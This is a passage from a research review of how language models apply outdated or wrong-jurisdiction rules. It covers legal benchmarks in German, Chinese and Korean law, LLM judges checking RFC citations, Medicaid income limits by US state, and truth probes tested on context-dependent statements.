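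| Before it, several provisions: ChatGPT-5.2 | 43 / 18 | 39 / 31 | 62 / 50 | 57 / 40 |
| Before it, several provisions: Claude Opus 4.5 | 26 / 10 | 64 / 58 | 79 / 67 | 74 / 52 |
| Before it, several provisions: DeepSeek v3.2 | 27 / 10 | 30 / 11 | 45 / 32 | 39 / 30 |

For facts after an amendment, the outcome scores from memory overstate what the models know, because many of the questions have only two possible outcomes, such as "valid" and "invalid", and a model can be right by luck. Neither model gave any answer from memory with fully correct reasoning. However, the prompt told the models to rely only on the legal texts provided and to give a set refusal if these were insufficient, and the memory setting provided no texts. Claude Sonnet 3.7 refused 22 times out of 115, so some of its low score comes from following the prompt, not from outdated knowledge. ChatGPT-5.1 never refused.

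Search helped Claude Sonnet 3.7 much more than ChatGPT-5.1 with new amendments. The share of answers that applied the right version rose from 5% to 56% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and from 14% to 17% for ChatGPT-5.1. Each model used its own search tool, and searching was optional. With dated statutes, both applied the right version in at least 70% of their answers.

Search was even less dependable for older facts. It raised Claude Opus 4.5's outcome score by 28 points on single-provision questions but slightly lowered ChatGPT-5.2's. Prior and colleagues split the questions about older facts at 30 October 2014. With web search, average outcome scores were 0.20 to 0.24 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, for facts after that date than for facts before it. In the other settings, scores for the two periods did not differ significantly. The gap with web search probably arises because search engines mostly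 return a statute's current text, which is more likely to differ from the applicable text the older the facts are. The researchers describe their evidence that the models are biased towards recent law as mixed.

Filtering by date improved outcome scores for every model and both kinds of error, although DeepSeek v3.2 still got only about half the questions right at best. The two ways of selecting provisions did about equally well, which suggests excluding the wrong versions matters more than how the search ranks the rest. The researchers report that accuracy dropped substantially on a subset of questions when they removed the filter, but they give no figures.

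Filtering is easy here because each question states the date of the facts, which a simple text pattern can find. In a real dispute, the contract may date from 2016, the breach from 2020 and the lawsuit from 2022. Somebody has to decide which date determines the law before a program can filter by it.

### Knowing the versions and choosing between them

Two studies of Chinese law distinguish knowing a statute's history from being able to use it. In *LexKairos*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested what models knew from memory. They named a statute and a date, such as the Arbitration Law on 2 March 1998, and asked which version was in force. The best of eight models, Gemini 3 Flash, was right on 60.6% of 452 questions. When they instead named a version and asked whether it was in force on a given date, Gemini 3 Flash was right 92.9% of the time, though guessing would give about 50%.

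Both scores come from the model's "thinking" mode, in which it writes out its reasoning before answering. For OpenAI's GPT-5.4, thinking raised the score for checking a version from 66.9% to 90.8% but left the score for naming a version at about 59%. Reasoning helps the model compare dates, but it can't supply the name of an amendment the model doesn't recall.

In 85% of the version-naming errors, averaged across the models, the model named the right statute but got the version label wrong. With thinking turned off, GPT-5.4 usually left the label out. LegalOne-8B, a smaller model trained on legal text, more often added an amendment label when the original version was in force. Under the test's rules, a statute's name without a label means the original version, so an answer with a missing label counts as a claim about superseded law even if the model meant the statute in general.

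*When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models choose the version of the law that applies to a case. China's Civil Code replaced several older statutes in January 2021. Courts generally apply the law in force when the relevant events happened, with exceptions such as when the older law has a gap. A judge ruling in 2023 may therefore have to apply the old Contract Law. The researchers collected 51,956 civil judgments from 2022 to 2024, half of which applied the older statutes. They gave each model the facts and the plaintiff's claims without the court's reasoning, and compared the provisions it cited with those the court had cited.

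The score is the number of provisions the model cited in the right version, divided by the number of provisions that either the court or the model cited. Suppose a court applied two provisions of the old Contract Law. A model that cites one of them correctly but cites the Civil Code's counterpart to the other scores 1/2. If it also cites an irrelevant provision, it scores 1/3. So a low score can result from poor selection of provisions as well as from citing the wrong version.

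The nine models, in their most thorough reasoning modes, all scored above 0.70 on cases under the new Code and below 0.25 on cases under the older statutes. Citing the Code where an older statute applied accounted for 69% to 94% of each model's errors, and the reverse mistake for at most 14%. Because the researchers chose equal numbers of old-law and new-law cases, the average of the two scores does not estimate how a model would do on a random Chinese lawsuit. If most disputes fall under the Code, citing it by default will often be harmless.

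Missing knowledge explains little of this. The models were right 88% to 100% of the time when shown the text of a provision and asked whether it came from the Code or an older statute. All of them also scored over 80% on 16 questions about the rules for choosing between the two. But neither kind of knowledge is enough if a model doesn't check which version applies. These results look better than those of Li and colleagues partly because the models only had to pick between two versions, whereas *LexKairos* required models to produce the version's exact name.

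Models scored higher on old-law cases when Huang and colleagues gave them a hint to consider when the events happened and whether the law applies retroactively, without saying which version to choose. At medium reasoning effort, GPT-5.4's score rose from 0.20 to 0.47 and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 0.13 to 0.50. Claude Opus 4.6's rose only from about 0.02 to about 0.1. The comparison included only old-law cases, so it doesn't show whether the hint also makes models cite repealed statutes where the Code applies.

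The researchers also measured four models' uncertainty, meaning how widely they spread probability over possible next words, at the points in their reasoning where they discussed versions. With the hints, the models were more accurate but less certain. For example, with a more detailed hint, the thinking version of Qwen3-30B improved its score from 0.02 to 0.45, while its average uncertainty at those points rose by almost half. A detector that looks for uncertainty would have found less of it in the runs with more mistakes.

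In *CALRK-Bench*, Jung, Yoon and Cho (2026) found the same preference in Korean law even when the prompt described the change. They gave a model a summary of a judgment and a description of a later change in the law. The model then had to pick, from four options, the timing of the act and the trial that would let a court reach a similar result. With minimal reasoning, GPT-5 was right 60% of the time when the new rule governed but only 5% of the time when the old one did. Random guessing would give 25%, so the model was systematically favouring the new rule.

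With high reasoning effort, GPT-5's score on the old-rule questions rose to 49%, compared with 77% on the new-rule questions. In the Chinese study, extra reasoning seldom helped unless the prompt contained a hint. The Korean question already directs attention to timing, which may be why reasoning helped more there.

### Model judges and incomplete records

Companies sometimes have a second model check an answer before a user sees it, and may give that model a record of which documents are still in force. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested what happens when that record has gaps, using internet standards instead of laws. The Internet Engineering Task Force publishes these standards as numbered documents called RFCs. The publisher's index shows whether a newer RFC replaces an older one or only updates it and leaves it in force, so the right answers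 don't depend on legal interpretation.

For each of 48 replacements, the researchers wrote an answer that wrongly cited the replaced RFC. They also wrote three kinds of correct answer, which cited the new RFC, the old RFC for a date before its replacement existed, or a different old RFC that a newer one had updated but not replaced. They gave the judge the titles, dates and abstracts of the older and newer documents, but no sentence that mentioned the replacement. A wrong answer counted as caught only if the judge identified the cited RFC as replaced.

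Given a correct line from the record, each of the four judges caught 47 or 48 of the 48 wrong answers. A lookup in the record would catch all of them without a language model. The researchers then deleted half the replacements from the record, so it listed 24 replaced RFCs as "in force". In the table below, the first number in each cell is how many of the 24 wrong answers about these RFCs the judge caught. The second is how many of the 48 correct answers about updated RFCs it wrongly called out of date.

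| Judge | Documents only | Record says "in force" | Same record, with a warning that it is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 23 / 8 | 9 / 0 | 23 / 8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 / 6 | 1 / 0 | 22 / 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 / 9 | 9 / 4 | 17 / 7 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 / 6 | 0 / 0 | 5 / 1 |

Every judge did worse at catching these errors with the incomplete record than with no record. Most of the missed answers passed without comment. Even when the line read only "no replacement recorded", which was true, Gemini 3.1 Pro caught just six of the 24. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) reports similar deference in models working with EU law. The study altered the legal texts it supplied, for example by changing the dates on which rules took effect. Models tended to trust the altered texts too much, and larger models were more susceptible.

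With the warning, three of the judges regained most of the catches they had lost, but their false alarms also returned. The record was right about the updated RFCs, so a judge that weighed it against the documents would have had no reason to flag more of them. Shah and colleagues think the judges went back to working from the documents alone.

The false alarms suggest that the judges did that by treating resemblance as evidence of replacement. Every updated RFC that a judge flagged had almost the same title as the newer document beside it. When a replacement had a different title from the document it replaced, catches from the documents alone ranged from 13 of 15 for GPT-5.5 to two of 15 for Gemma. Relying on resemblance would often work for an amended statute, which repeats most of the old wording. It should help less with precedents, since an opinion that overrules another need not resemble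 it. Some of the flags are defensible. For example, one newer RFC introduces a new version of a protocol, and a reader who asks which document specifies the protocol might reasonably want that one.

Judges almost never objected to a replaced RFC when the question concerned a date before its replacement. Judging from the documents alone, only Claude Opus 4.5 raised such false alarms, three times out of 48. But in an earlier pilot, an open model with 32 billion parameters flagged nearly every old citation, whatever date the question concerned, so it would have scored well if the researchers had counted only the errors it caught.

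When given only the documents, the judges found fault with 10 to 22 of the 48 answers that correctly cited the current RFC, but only one complaint was that the citation was out of date or not yet published. The researchers suspect that the question provoked the other complaints because it used the older document's title. Counting every complaint as a judgement that the citation was not current would have made the reported rate of false alarms much higher.

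### Why the newest rule is the wrong target

In all of these tests, a claim must be true as of the date of the facts, which may be years before the date of the question. Always using the newest rule therefore prevents outdated claims but causes the reverse error of making claims that became true only after the date of the facts.

A detector that perfectly identifies answers relying on a superseded rule, and treats those answers as wrong, can still do worse than guessing at finding wrong answers. This would happen if it scored one right and one wrong answer to each of the 312 German questions, where the wrong answer always applied the wrong version of the rule. On the 115 questions about facts after an amendment, every wrong answer would rely on the old rule and every right answer on the new one, so the detector's AUROC would be 1.0. On the 197 questions about earlier facts, the right answers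 would rely on the old rule and the wrong answers on the new one, so the AUROC would be 0. The AUROC over the whole set would be about 0.37, but a test that covered only current law would give a perfect score.

On the old-law cases of Huang and colleagues, the same detector would flag correct answers and pass those that wrongly cite the Civil Code, by far the most common error. It would also flag all 48 correct citations of an RFC that predate its replacement. It would do better on questions about whether an overruled precedent still binds courts today, because the facts and the question have the same date.

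An experimenter can separate the two targets by stating each version of a rule for a date before the amendment and a date after it. "A German tenant must object to a notice of termination in a signed letter" is true for December 2024 and false for February 2025. The reverse holds for "A German tenant may object by email." A detector has to match the rule to the date to classify all four combinations correctly, just as a probe for the drinking age has to match the number to the place.

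## Tests of models on rules that differ by place

A model can answer with the wrong place's rule in two ways. It may default to the wrong place when the user names none, or retrieve the wrong rule for a place the user did name. Suppose a woman in Manchester asks a chatbot how old she has to be to buy beer, and it answers 21. If it answers 18 when she adds "in England", it can retrieve the English rule but had defaulted to the United States. If it still answers 21, it has failed to retrieve the English rule or to connect it with England.

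*Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues, 2025) compares answers to questions about culture with and without the country named. When asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, OpenAI's GPT-4o answered "orange", as an American would. When asked about pumpkins in Japan, it answered "green", which is right for most pumpkins there.

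They also tested seven models on two-option questions, such as which of two names is more common. One version was in Turkish, Russian, French or Bengali and mentioned no country. The other was in English and began with "I live in" and the country's name. Accuracy was higher on the English version, by 22 points for Google's Gemma 2 27B and 37 points for Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Adding one local word, such as the name of a dish, closed much of the gap. So the models could often produce the right local answer but didn't do so without a cue.

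### The country a chatbot assumes

In *Which Institutional Frameworks Do Chatbots Assume?*, Wang and Suresh (2026) wrote 60 short prompts about legal and administrative topics, such as taxes, employment and courts, without naming a country. One prompt was "Minimum wage setting mechanisms". They gave every prompt to four models from American developers and three from Chinese ones, in both English and Mandarin Chinese and under three different instructions, which produced 2,520 responses. A bilingual annotator recorded whether each response relied on one country's rules, compared several countries or stayed general. A second person independently labelled 150 of the responses and agreed with the first on 83%.

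The table gives the share of responses that relied on US rules for English prompts and on China's rules for Chinese prompts.

| Instruction | English prompts, US rules | Chinese prompts, China's rules |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23.6% | 51.0% |
| Answer helpfully, directly and concisely | 25.2% | 45.2% |
| Give only one answer | 74.5% | 53.3% |

Without an instruction, most responses to English prompts compared countries or explained general principles. The instruction to give only one answer, which did not mention countries, tripled the share that relied on US rules. It made little difference to responses to Chinese prompts.

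Which country's rules a model gave depended more on the language of the prompt than on where its developer was based. When instructed to give a single answer, the Chinese models gave US rules for 81% of the English prompts, and the American models gave China's rules for 59% of the Chinese prompts.

Wang and Suresh removed the names of countries, statutes and agencies from their prompts, but the wording still contains hints about the country. The English prompts refer to "labor unions", where a British user would write "trade unions". The Chinese prompts use simplified characters, which are standard in mainland China and Singapore but not in Taiwan or Hong Kong. A model that assumed the United States or China may have been responding to these cues as well as to the language. Wang and Suresh acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of language from the effects of the translated wording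 or of hidden instructions that companies add to their services.

The assumption is also often correct. Someone who asks in Chinese about unemployment insurance may well live in China, but a Chinese student in Ohio would get the wrong country's rules. The audit measured what the models assumed, not how often real users received rules that didn't apply to them.

The Open University's law school put six questions from its free legal clinic to early versions of ChatGPT, Bing and Bard, and found that the first answers often relied on American law without making this clear. Knowing that a user is in the UK may not be enough, because Scotland, Northern Ireland, and England and Wales have different laws on some subjects. UKTN's *Consumer group warns against trusting AI financial advice* (2025) reports that the consumer group Which? tested six chatbots and criticised them for not explaining that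 some rules differ between parts of the UK.

A model that can't tell where the user is can ask, or it can state which place its answer covers. *WildSEEK* (2026), a test of how models answer people who are looking for information, gives no credit to a response that presents US agencies or dollar amounts as though they applied everywhere when the user's location is unknown. It gives full credit for the same content if the response labels it as American. The label turns a claim that might not apply to the user into a true claim about the United States.

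### Los Angeles, London and Sydney

Telling a model the place doesn't guarantee a correct answer. In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) took 100 posts from a legal advice forum on Reddit and rewrote them as short problems about housing, employment, family matters, or crime and traffic. They removed obvious clues to the country, then told each model that the problem had arisen in Los Angeles, London or Sydney. The model had to answer the question, cite a specific provision and summarise it. Two lawyers looked up the provisions and checked the summaries.

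The models were GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all from 2024. Across the three models, 45% of responses for Los Angeles, 55% for London and 61% for Sydney contained at least a minor error. The rates for major errors alone were 24%, 37% and 46%. Current models probably make fewer errors, so the differences between the cities are more informative than the rates themselves.

One reason for the differences may be that models have more text to learn from about national laws than about state laws, since people presumably write more about them. In the Sydney results, the models cited Australia's national Fair Work Act 33 times and made errors in 39% of those responses. They cited the Residential Tenancies Act, which applies only in the state of New South Wales, 32 times and made errors every time. But the two laws also differ in subject, and the models did worse on housing than on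 employment in all three cities.

How each place organises its law may matter too. The models cited 37 different laws for Los Angeles, mostly California's large codes, compared with 78 for London.

Curran and colleagues counted a response as an error when its summary didn't match the provision it cited. For example, a model correctly told a Los Angeles tenant that a landlord has 21 days to return a deposit, but they counted this as a minor error because it cited the wrong subsection. The labels therefore don't show how many of the wrong answers for Sydney were rules from London or Los Angeles.

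They also asked each question ten times and checked the most common response. The more often that response recurred word for word, the less likely it was to be wrong. But an answer that is correct only for another place can still recur every time.

### Matching conclusions to legal systems

A 16-year-old buys a paid online membership. In China, the contract's validity may depend on whether a guardian ratifies it. In California, the minor may be able to cancel it, and in Germany it may require a legal representative's approval. Yang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *CROSSLEX*, built 6,149 questions from cases like this, in which the facts stay the same and the legal system changes. The questions cover 55 legal issues and come in three forms:

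- Answer for one named legal system.
- Choose the option that gives the right combination of conclusions for all three systems.
- Match each system to its own conclusion from a list of candidates.

The table gives the percentage correct for five of the 17 models. In the last column, a model had to match all three systems correctly.

| Model | One system | Combination | Matching |
|---|---|---|---|
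| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3 | 98.7 | 86.9 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 97.8 | 99.6 | 71.8 |
| GPT-5.6 | 99.6 | 98.1 | 43.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100 | 99.1 | 40.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.1 | 97.0 | 27.6 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that models can recognise plausible legal conclusions but often fail to match each one to the right legal system. If so, a model could have learned the English and American drinking ages and still assign them to the wrong countries.

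The results for GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro don't fit this explanation well. GPT-5.6 matched China correctly in 47.6% of cases, California in 46.6%, Germany in 50.7%, and all three in 43.7%. If these percentages cover the same questions, it got all three wrong in at least 42.5% of them, because it got at least one right in at most 57.5% (43.7 + 3.9 + 2.9 + 7.0). A model that confused Chinese and German law would usually still get California right. Getting all three wrong this often suggests a problem with how the model understood the task or formatted its answer. Llama 3.3 70B seems more likely to have confused the laws, since it was correct 78% of the time for California but only 42% for China.

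Another reason for caution is that the researchers kept a question only if GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2 all agreed on the answer, and then had lawyers review it. This may explain why GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored nearly 100% on the first two forms. But it also makes the results on the matching questions odd, because the successors of all three models failed more than half of them, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which got 30.4% right.

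### Medicaid limits in 51 jurisdictions

None of these tests traces a wrong answer to another specific place. Feng (2026), in *Right Number, Wrong State?*, tried to do this with the income limits for Medicaid, the US health insurance programme. States set many of these limits themselves, and because the limits are numbers, a researcher can compare a wrong answer with every other state's limit.

Feng worded every question as "As of July 2025, what is [quantity] in [state]?" The three quantities were the highest limit for coverage during pregnancy, the highest limit for infants, and the standard for parents and caretakers. There were 153 questions, one for each quantity in each of the 50 states and the District of Columbia. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 answered each question twice, without web search and with little or no reasoning.

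The correct values came from a data book by the Medicaid and CHIP Payment and Access Commission (MACPAC), which gives the limits as percentages of the federal poverty level. Medicaid can ignore an amount of income equal to 5% of the poverty level, so some sources report a limit of 31% as 36%. Each question specified which of the two figures to give.

Feng fixed the scoring rules before collecting the results. Each readable answer went into the first of these categories that fitted:

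1. The correct value.
2. The state's own value in the other reporting version.
3. The state's own value from an earlier year, back to 2018.
4. A common federal figure (100%, 133% or 138%).
5. Another state's current value, in either version.
6. None of these.

An answer counted as reproducible only if the model gave the same number both times. The table shows how the 153 questions came out.

| Result | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
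|---|---|---|
| Correct both times | 74 | 56 |
| Own value, other reporting version | 6 | 11 |
| Own value from an earlier year | 16 | 22 |
| Federal figure | 6 | 8 |
| Another state's current value | 25 | 10 |
| No match | 15 | 11 |
| Different numbers on the two tries | 11 | 35 |

By this count, GPT-5.6 Sol gave more misplaced answers than outdated ones, while the reverse was true of Claude Sonnet 5.5. All the errors above the last row recurred, so asking the model twice would not have exposed them.

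Both models did worst on the standard for parents, which GPT-5.6 Sol got right in 28% of responses and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 21%. Many states set this standard in dollars, so its value as a percentage of the poverty level changes when the poverty level does. Iowa's standard was 44% in MACPAC's table for July 2024 and 41% a year later. A model that learned the percentage from a slightly older document would be wrong even if the state had not changed its rule.

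### Oklahoma and 41%

Claude Sonnet 5.5 was asked twice for Oklahoma's Medicaid income limit for parents and answered 41% of the poverty level both times. The correct figure is 31%, according to MACPAC's *Medicaid Income Eligibility Levels as a Percentage of the Federal Poverty Level* (2026). For a parent with two children, the poverty level in 2025 was $26,650 a year, so the wrong answer puts the limit at about $10,930 instead of about $8,260. A parent above the limit may still qualify through Oklahoma's separate coverage for low-income adults.

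The answer equals both Iowa's current standard and Oklahoma's standard from 2018. Feng classed it as outdated rather than misplaced because the scoring checks Oklahoma's own values before Iowa's. The answer didn't match 31% or 36%, the same standard with the extra 5 points, so the 2018 standard was the first match.

The same model answers give different numbers of misplaced answers depending on the counting rule. Feng counted 25 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 10 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Counting every reproducible wrong answer that equals another state's value would give 47 and 37. Checking only some of the earlier years gives 32 and 16. A stricter check, which also excludes any answer equal to some other figure in the state's own data-book entries, gives 15 and 8.

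Some answers are still good candidates for real substitution. Claude Sonnet 5.5 gave 218% as Indiana's limit for pregnancy coverage, which matches Kentucky's limit but no Indiana value from 2018 to 2025. GPT-5.6 Sol gave New York's 405% as the limit for infants in New Mexico. But a match may be a coincidence, because each quantity has only 30 to 36 distinct values across the 51 jurisdictions.

Feng also tested whether a model tended to give values it knew for one state as wrong answers for others. The test found no significant effect for either model, but only 35 state values were unique enough to use, so it could easily have missed a real effect.

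### Why the answer can't reveal its source

The choice to check Oklahoma before Iowa is a convention. In GT-FENG, published a few weeks later, Feng dropped the fixed order and kept every match. As before, G(q, j, t, d) is the value that a rule sets for a quantity, jurisdiction, time and definition. If a question asks about the index (Q, J, T, D), R is the set of documented rules and A is the wrong answer, then the match set is

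M = {(q, j, t, d) in R : (q, j, t, d) ≠ (Q, J, T, D) and G(q, j, t, d) = A}.

For Oklahoma's 41%, M contains three rules: Iowa's current standard, which differs from the question in place; Oklahoma's 2018 standard, which differs in time; and Oklahoma's 2022 standard with the extra 5 points, which differs in both time and definition. GT-FENG therefore labels the answer ambiguous.

The source of an answer can be uncertain even when the type of error is clear. GPT-5.6 Sol gave 305% as the pregnancy limit in Massachusetts, where the limit is 205%. In these records, 305% matches only the current limits in Missouri and West Virginia, so the answer is misplaced, but it could have come from either state.

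Feng's proof implies that no procedure can use the question, the answer and the records to determine which of the matching rules the model used. Collecting more records doesn't help, because they would be the same whichever rule the model used.

A procedure can be right most of the time if it starts from a good assumption about which errors are common. Feng tested this by putting a reference entry in the prompt, so the source of the answer was known. Seven open-weight models repeated the planted number in 90% of their answers. With full records, assuming that a matching value came from the asked state gave the right source for every answer copied from that state's 2018 figure, but for only 57% of answers copied from another state. When the records contained only other states' current values, about half of the planted 2018 figures looked misplaced, although all were outdated.

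Yes-or-no answers contain even less information about their source. Feng turned the Medicaid questions into questions about whether a limit exceeds a threshold. All 910 reproducible wrong answers matched multiple sources, an average of about 47 to 51 depending on the model. Truth-probe datasets consist of true and false statements, so a wrong verdict on one would be just as hard to trace.

### How many errors belong only to other states

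A large set of answers can show a pattern even when the individual answers can't be traced. Feng collected nine models' answers to the same 153 questions and kept the 981 wrong answers that a model had given twice. When Feng compared these only with other states' current values, 575 (58.6%) matched. Feng then added federal figures and the asked state's other reporting version, earlier values and other data-book figures to the comparison. Only 325 answers (33.1%) matched another state's value and none of the added figures.

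Part of this 25.5-percentage-point fall would happen with any set of answers, because a longer list of numbers produces more accidental matches. To estimate that part, Feng shuffled each model's answers between states, so that a number given for Ohio might be scored as an answer about Utah. The share then fell by about 15 points. The remaining 10.3 points (95% confidence interval 7.0 to 13.8), about 40% of the fall, depend on which state the model was asked about.

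This excess was 20 to 32 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, and much smaller or absent for the other five. The weakest models often repeated the same number for many states, and shuffling barely changes such answers. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, 77% of the wrong answers matched some record for the state in question, compared with 19% after shuffling. So when one of the better models gets a state's limit wrong, it has often given that state's number for another year or under another definition.

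Feng also measured how many matches with other states could be coincidences, by replacing each wrong answer with nearby numbers. If O of W wrong answers match only the chosen kind of rule, and nearby numbers would match N times on average, the "FENG value" is

(O − N) / (W − N).

The FENG value is 0 if a model's wrong answers match another state's current value no more often than nearby numbers do, and 1 if every wrong answer matches. GPT-5.6 Sol gave 68 wrong answers, of which 47 matched, and its FENG value was 0.50. This implies that nearby numbers would have produced about 26 matches (N), more than half as many as the model's answers did.

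The same analysis of unemployment insurance found a smaller fall, from 27.5% to 19.9%, of which 3.7 points exceeded the shuffled baseline. The records therefore matter more for some subjects than for others.

### What activations would have to add

Feng's proof leaves open whether activations could reveal the source of an answer. But finding information about Iowa in the activations would not show that the Oklahoma answer came from Iowa. Documents often list the states' limits together, so a question about one state might activate information about others that has no effect on the answer. An experimenter who reads the activations after the model has written "41" might find information about Iowa only because that number is associated with Iowa.

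To find out what the model used, an experimenter has to change something and see whether the answer changes. Marks and Tegmark used one such method, activation patching, to copy activations from a prompt about Toronto into one about Chicago. According to *PatchLens* (2026), if the output shifts towards the first prompt's answer, the copied activation was enough to produce that answer, and if the output doesn't change, the relevant information was elsewhere.

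This test has the same problem as before for Oklahoma, because copying activations from a question about Iowa would probably produce 41%, which the model was already answering. The experimenter first has to make the possible sources give different figures. For example, they could train the model further until it gives Iowa's standard as 47%, then ask about Oklahoma again. If the Oklahoma answer also moves to 47%, it depended on Iowa's value. If it stays at 41%, Oklahoma's own earlier figures become a more likely source.

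Such training can disturb neighbouring facts, so the experiment needs controls. Changing the value for Kansas, whose standard is 33%, should not change the model's answer for Oklahoma. *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It* (2026) used similar controls in a patching experiment, comparing activations for the same fact with activations for a different fact and with random vectors of the same size.

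The method should also be tested on answers whose source is known. Feng's planted sources were in the prompt, and copying a number from the prompt may work differently from recalling it. It would be better to plant the sources in the training data, perhaps with invented states and limits. Outside researchers can't see the activations of GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Sonnet 5.5, but they can see those of Llama 3.3 70B by running it themselves. Llama gave 96 reproducible wrong answers, 60 of which each matched at least two documented sources.

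Researchers have made more progress on the other failure, in which a model assumes the wrong place. Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Within*, gave three open-weight models 9,261 scenarios about social norms in 75 countries, such as whether a host should open a present in front of the guest. They recorded the activation just before the answer, with and without the country's name in the prompt. Naming the United States changed the activation least in all three models, so the activation with no country named was closest to the one for the United States. The more a country's name changed the activation, the more it tended to improve the answers, with correlations between 0.49 and 0.65.

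The researchers also tested whether wrong answers meant that the model lacked the right knowledge. When the prompt named the country, 58.8% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers matched that country's documented norm. When the prompt also stated the opposite norm, only 18.0% did. When the researchers then stopped the model from using the words of the false norm while it answered, the figure rose to 58.0%, showing that the false statement had overridden knowledge the model still had.

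In the Medicaid questions, the prompt contains no false statement to block. Any conflict is between things the model learned in training, and more than one of them may influence the answer. For example, text about Iowa and old text about Oklahoma could both have made "41" more likely. Changing either one might then lower the probability of "41" without changing the answer, so an experimenter should measure both.

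## Truth probes tested when the context changes

To detect misplaced claims, a truth probe should score "The legal drinking age is 18" high after "I live in London" and low after "I live in Albany". The score should hardly change when the user adds something irrelevant, such as what they had for lunch. Researchers have tested probes for both behaviors, though mostly with science facts, picture descriptions and role-play rather than laws.

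### Relevant, unrelated and scrambled premises

*Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) measured how a probe's score for one statement, the hypothesis, changed when another statement, the premise, came before it. Some of the statements came from school science questions. For a question about whether New York's shortest period of daylight is in December or June, the premises are that New York is in the northern hemisphere and that December is winter there, and the hypothesis is that a particular answer is correct. Other statements described pictures that the model could not see, such as the premise "Four children are playing in some water," which supports the hypothesis "The children are wet."

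The researchers scored each hypothesis without a premise and with four kinds of premise:

- Affirmed: the prompt calls the premise "correct".
- Negated: the prompt calls the same premise "incorrect".
- Unrelated: a premise about something else replaces it.
- Scrambled: random letters replace it.

Write p(h) for the score without a premise, p(h; q⁺) for the score after the affirmed premise and p(h; q⁻) for the score after the negated one. The premise effect is

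PE = p(h; q⁺) − p(h).

It should be positive if the premise supports the hypothesis and negative if the premise contradicts it. One error score adds up the effects that go the wrong way. The other four divide a change by the premise effect, so a value of 1 means a change as large as the one the real premise caused:

- E1 = |p(h; scrambled) − p(h)| / |PE|
- E2 = |p(h; unrelated) − p(h)| / |PE|
- E3 = [p(h; q⁻) − p(h)] / PE, or 0 if this is negative
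- E4 = |p(h; q⁻) − p(h; q⁺)| / |PE|

E3 and E4 reflect opposite views of how a model should treat a negated premise. If the model accepts the prompt's labels, a supporting premise labeled incorrect should not raise the score, so E3 should be 0. If the model relies on its own assessment of the premise, the label should not affect the score, so E4 should be 0. E3 and E4 can't both be 0. Suppose a hypothesis scores 0.5 alone, 0.8 after the affirmed premise, 0.6 after the negated one and 0.65 after random letters. Then PE is 0.3, E1 is 0.5, E3 is 0.33 and E4 is 0.67.

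The table gives average scores for logistic-regression probes on Llama-2-7B, each from the layer with the best accuracy.

| Statements and fitting data | Supported, premise affirmed | Supported, premise negated | Contradicted, premise negated | Contradicted, premise affirmed | E1 | E2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science, fitted without premises | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.41 | 0.24 | 1.04 | 0.90 |
| Science, fitted with premises | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.52 | 0.58 |
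| Pictures, fitted without premises | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.99 | 1.11 |
| Pictures, fitted with premises | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.19 | 0.10 | 0.57 | 0.72 |

The first row shows that a probe can respond to relevant context even if its fitting data contained none. The model may already have learned the answers to the science questions, so the 0.78 may not come only from the premises. But changing "correct" to "incorrect" in the premises lowered the score of the same hypotheses to 0.59.

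Random letters also moved the same probe's score by about as much as a real premise did (E1 = 1.04). E1 ignores the direction of the change, so the letters may have pushed some scores up and others down. Fitting the probe on prompts with premises halved E1. Using a larger model did not help. For Llama-2-13B, the probe fitted to science questions without premises had an E1 of 1.80 and an E2 of 1.45.

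E2 probably overstates the problem for the pictures. If the prompt describes a picture as showing a bald man walking down the street, that is a good reason to doubt that it shows men eating in a restaurant, so an "unrelated" description of this kind should change the score.

The probes failed more clearly on the picture descriptions. When the prompt labeled "Four children are playing in some water" an incorrect description, the model had no other information about the picture, and so no reason to believe "The children are wet". Yet across such cases the average score only fell from 0.90 to 0.81 with one probe and rose slightly with the other. These probes seem to respond more to what a premise mentions than to whether it is presented as true. A similar probe might give "The legal drinking age is 18" a high score after "I don't live in London".

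Schouten and colleagues found that at every layer where a probe beat guessing, the premises affected its output. They also compared two versions of another model, OLMo-7B. In later layers, the version trained to follow instructions was more sensitive to whether a premise was marked as correct in the prompt, which suggests that such training makes a model more likely to accept claims in a prompt.

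They then tested whether the model uses the direction a probe finds. In layers 8 to 14 of Llama-2-13B, they shifted the activations at the end of each affirmed premise towards "false". Scores for supported hypotheses fell by at most about ten percentage points, and scores for contradicted hypotheses rose. If the shift had only carried over to later words, both would have fallen. This is good evidence that the model uses something along that direction to relate one sentence to the next. But they measured the effect with the same probe direction, so the test doesn't show that the model's answers would change.

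### Facts supplied in the prompt

Some premises only make a claim more likely, but a chatbot's prompt often contains a document that settles it, such as the text of a statute. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) fitted probes to simple statements with no context and tested them on Llama-3.1-8B with passages in the prompt. The tasks were science questions, yes-no questions and summaries of news articles. They report that the probes generalised to all three.

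The passages for the two question sets mostly state real facts, so a probe could succeed by detecting what the model has learned, without using the passage. The news summaries are a better test because whether a summary fits an article depends on that article's details. A stronger test would supply a passage that contradicts what the model has learned. Bao and colleagues note that following a false passage is acceptable when the task is to report what the passage says, but not when it is to state facts.

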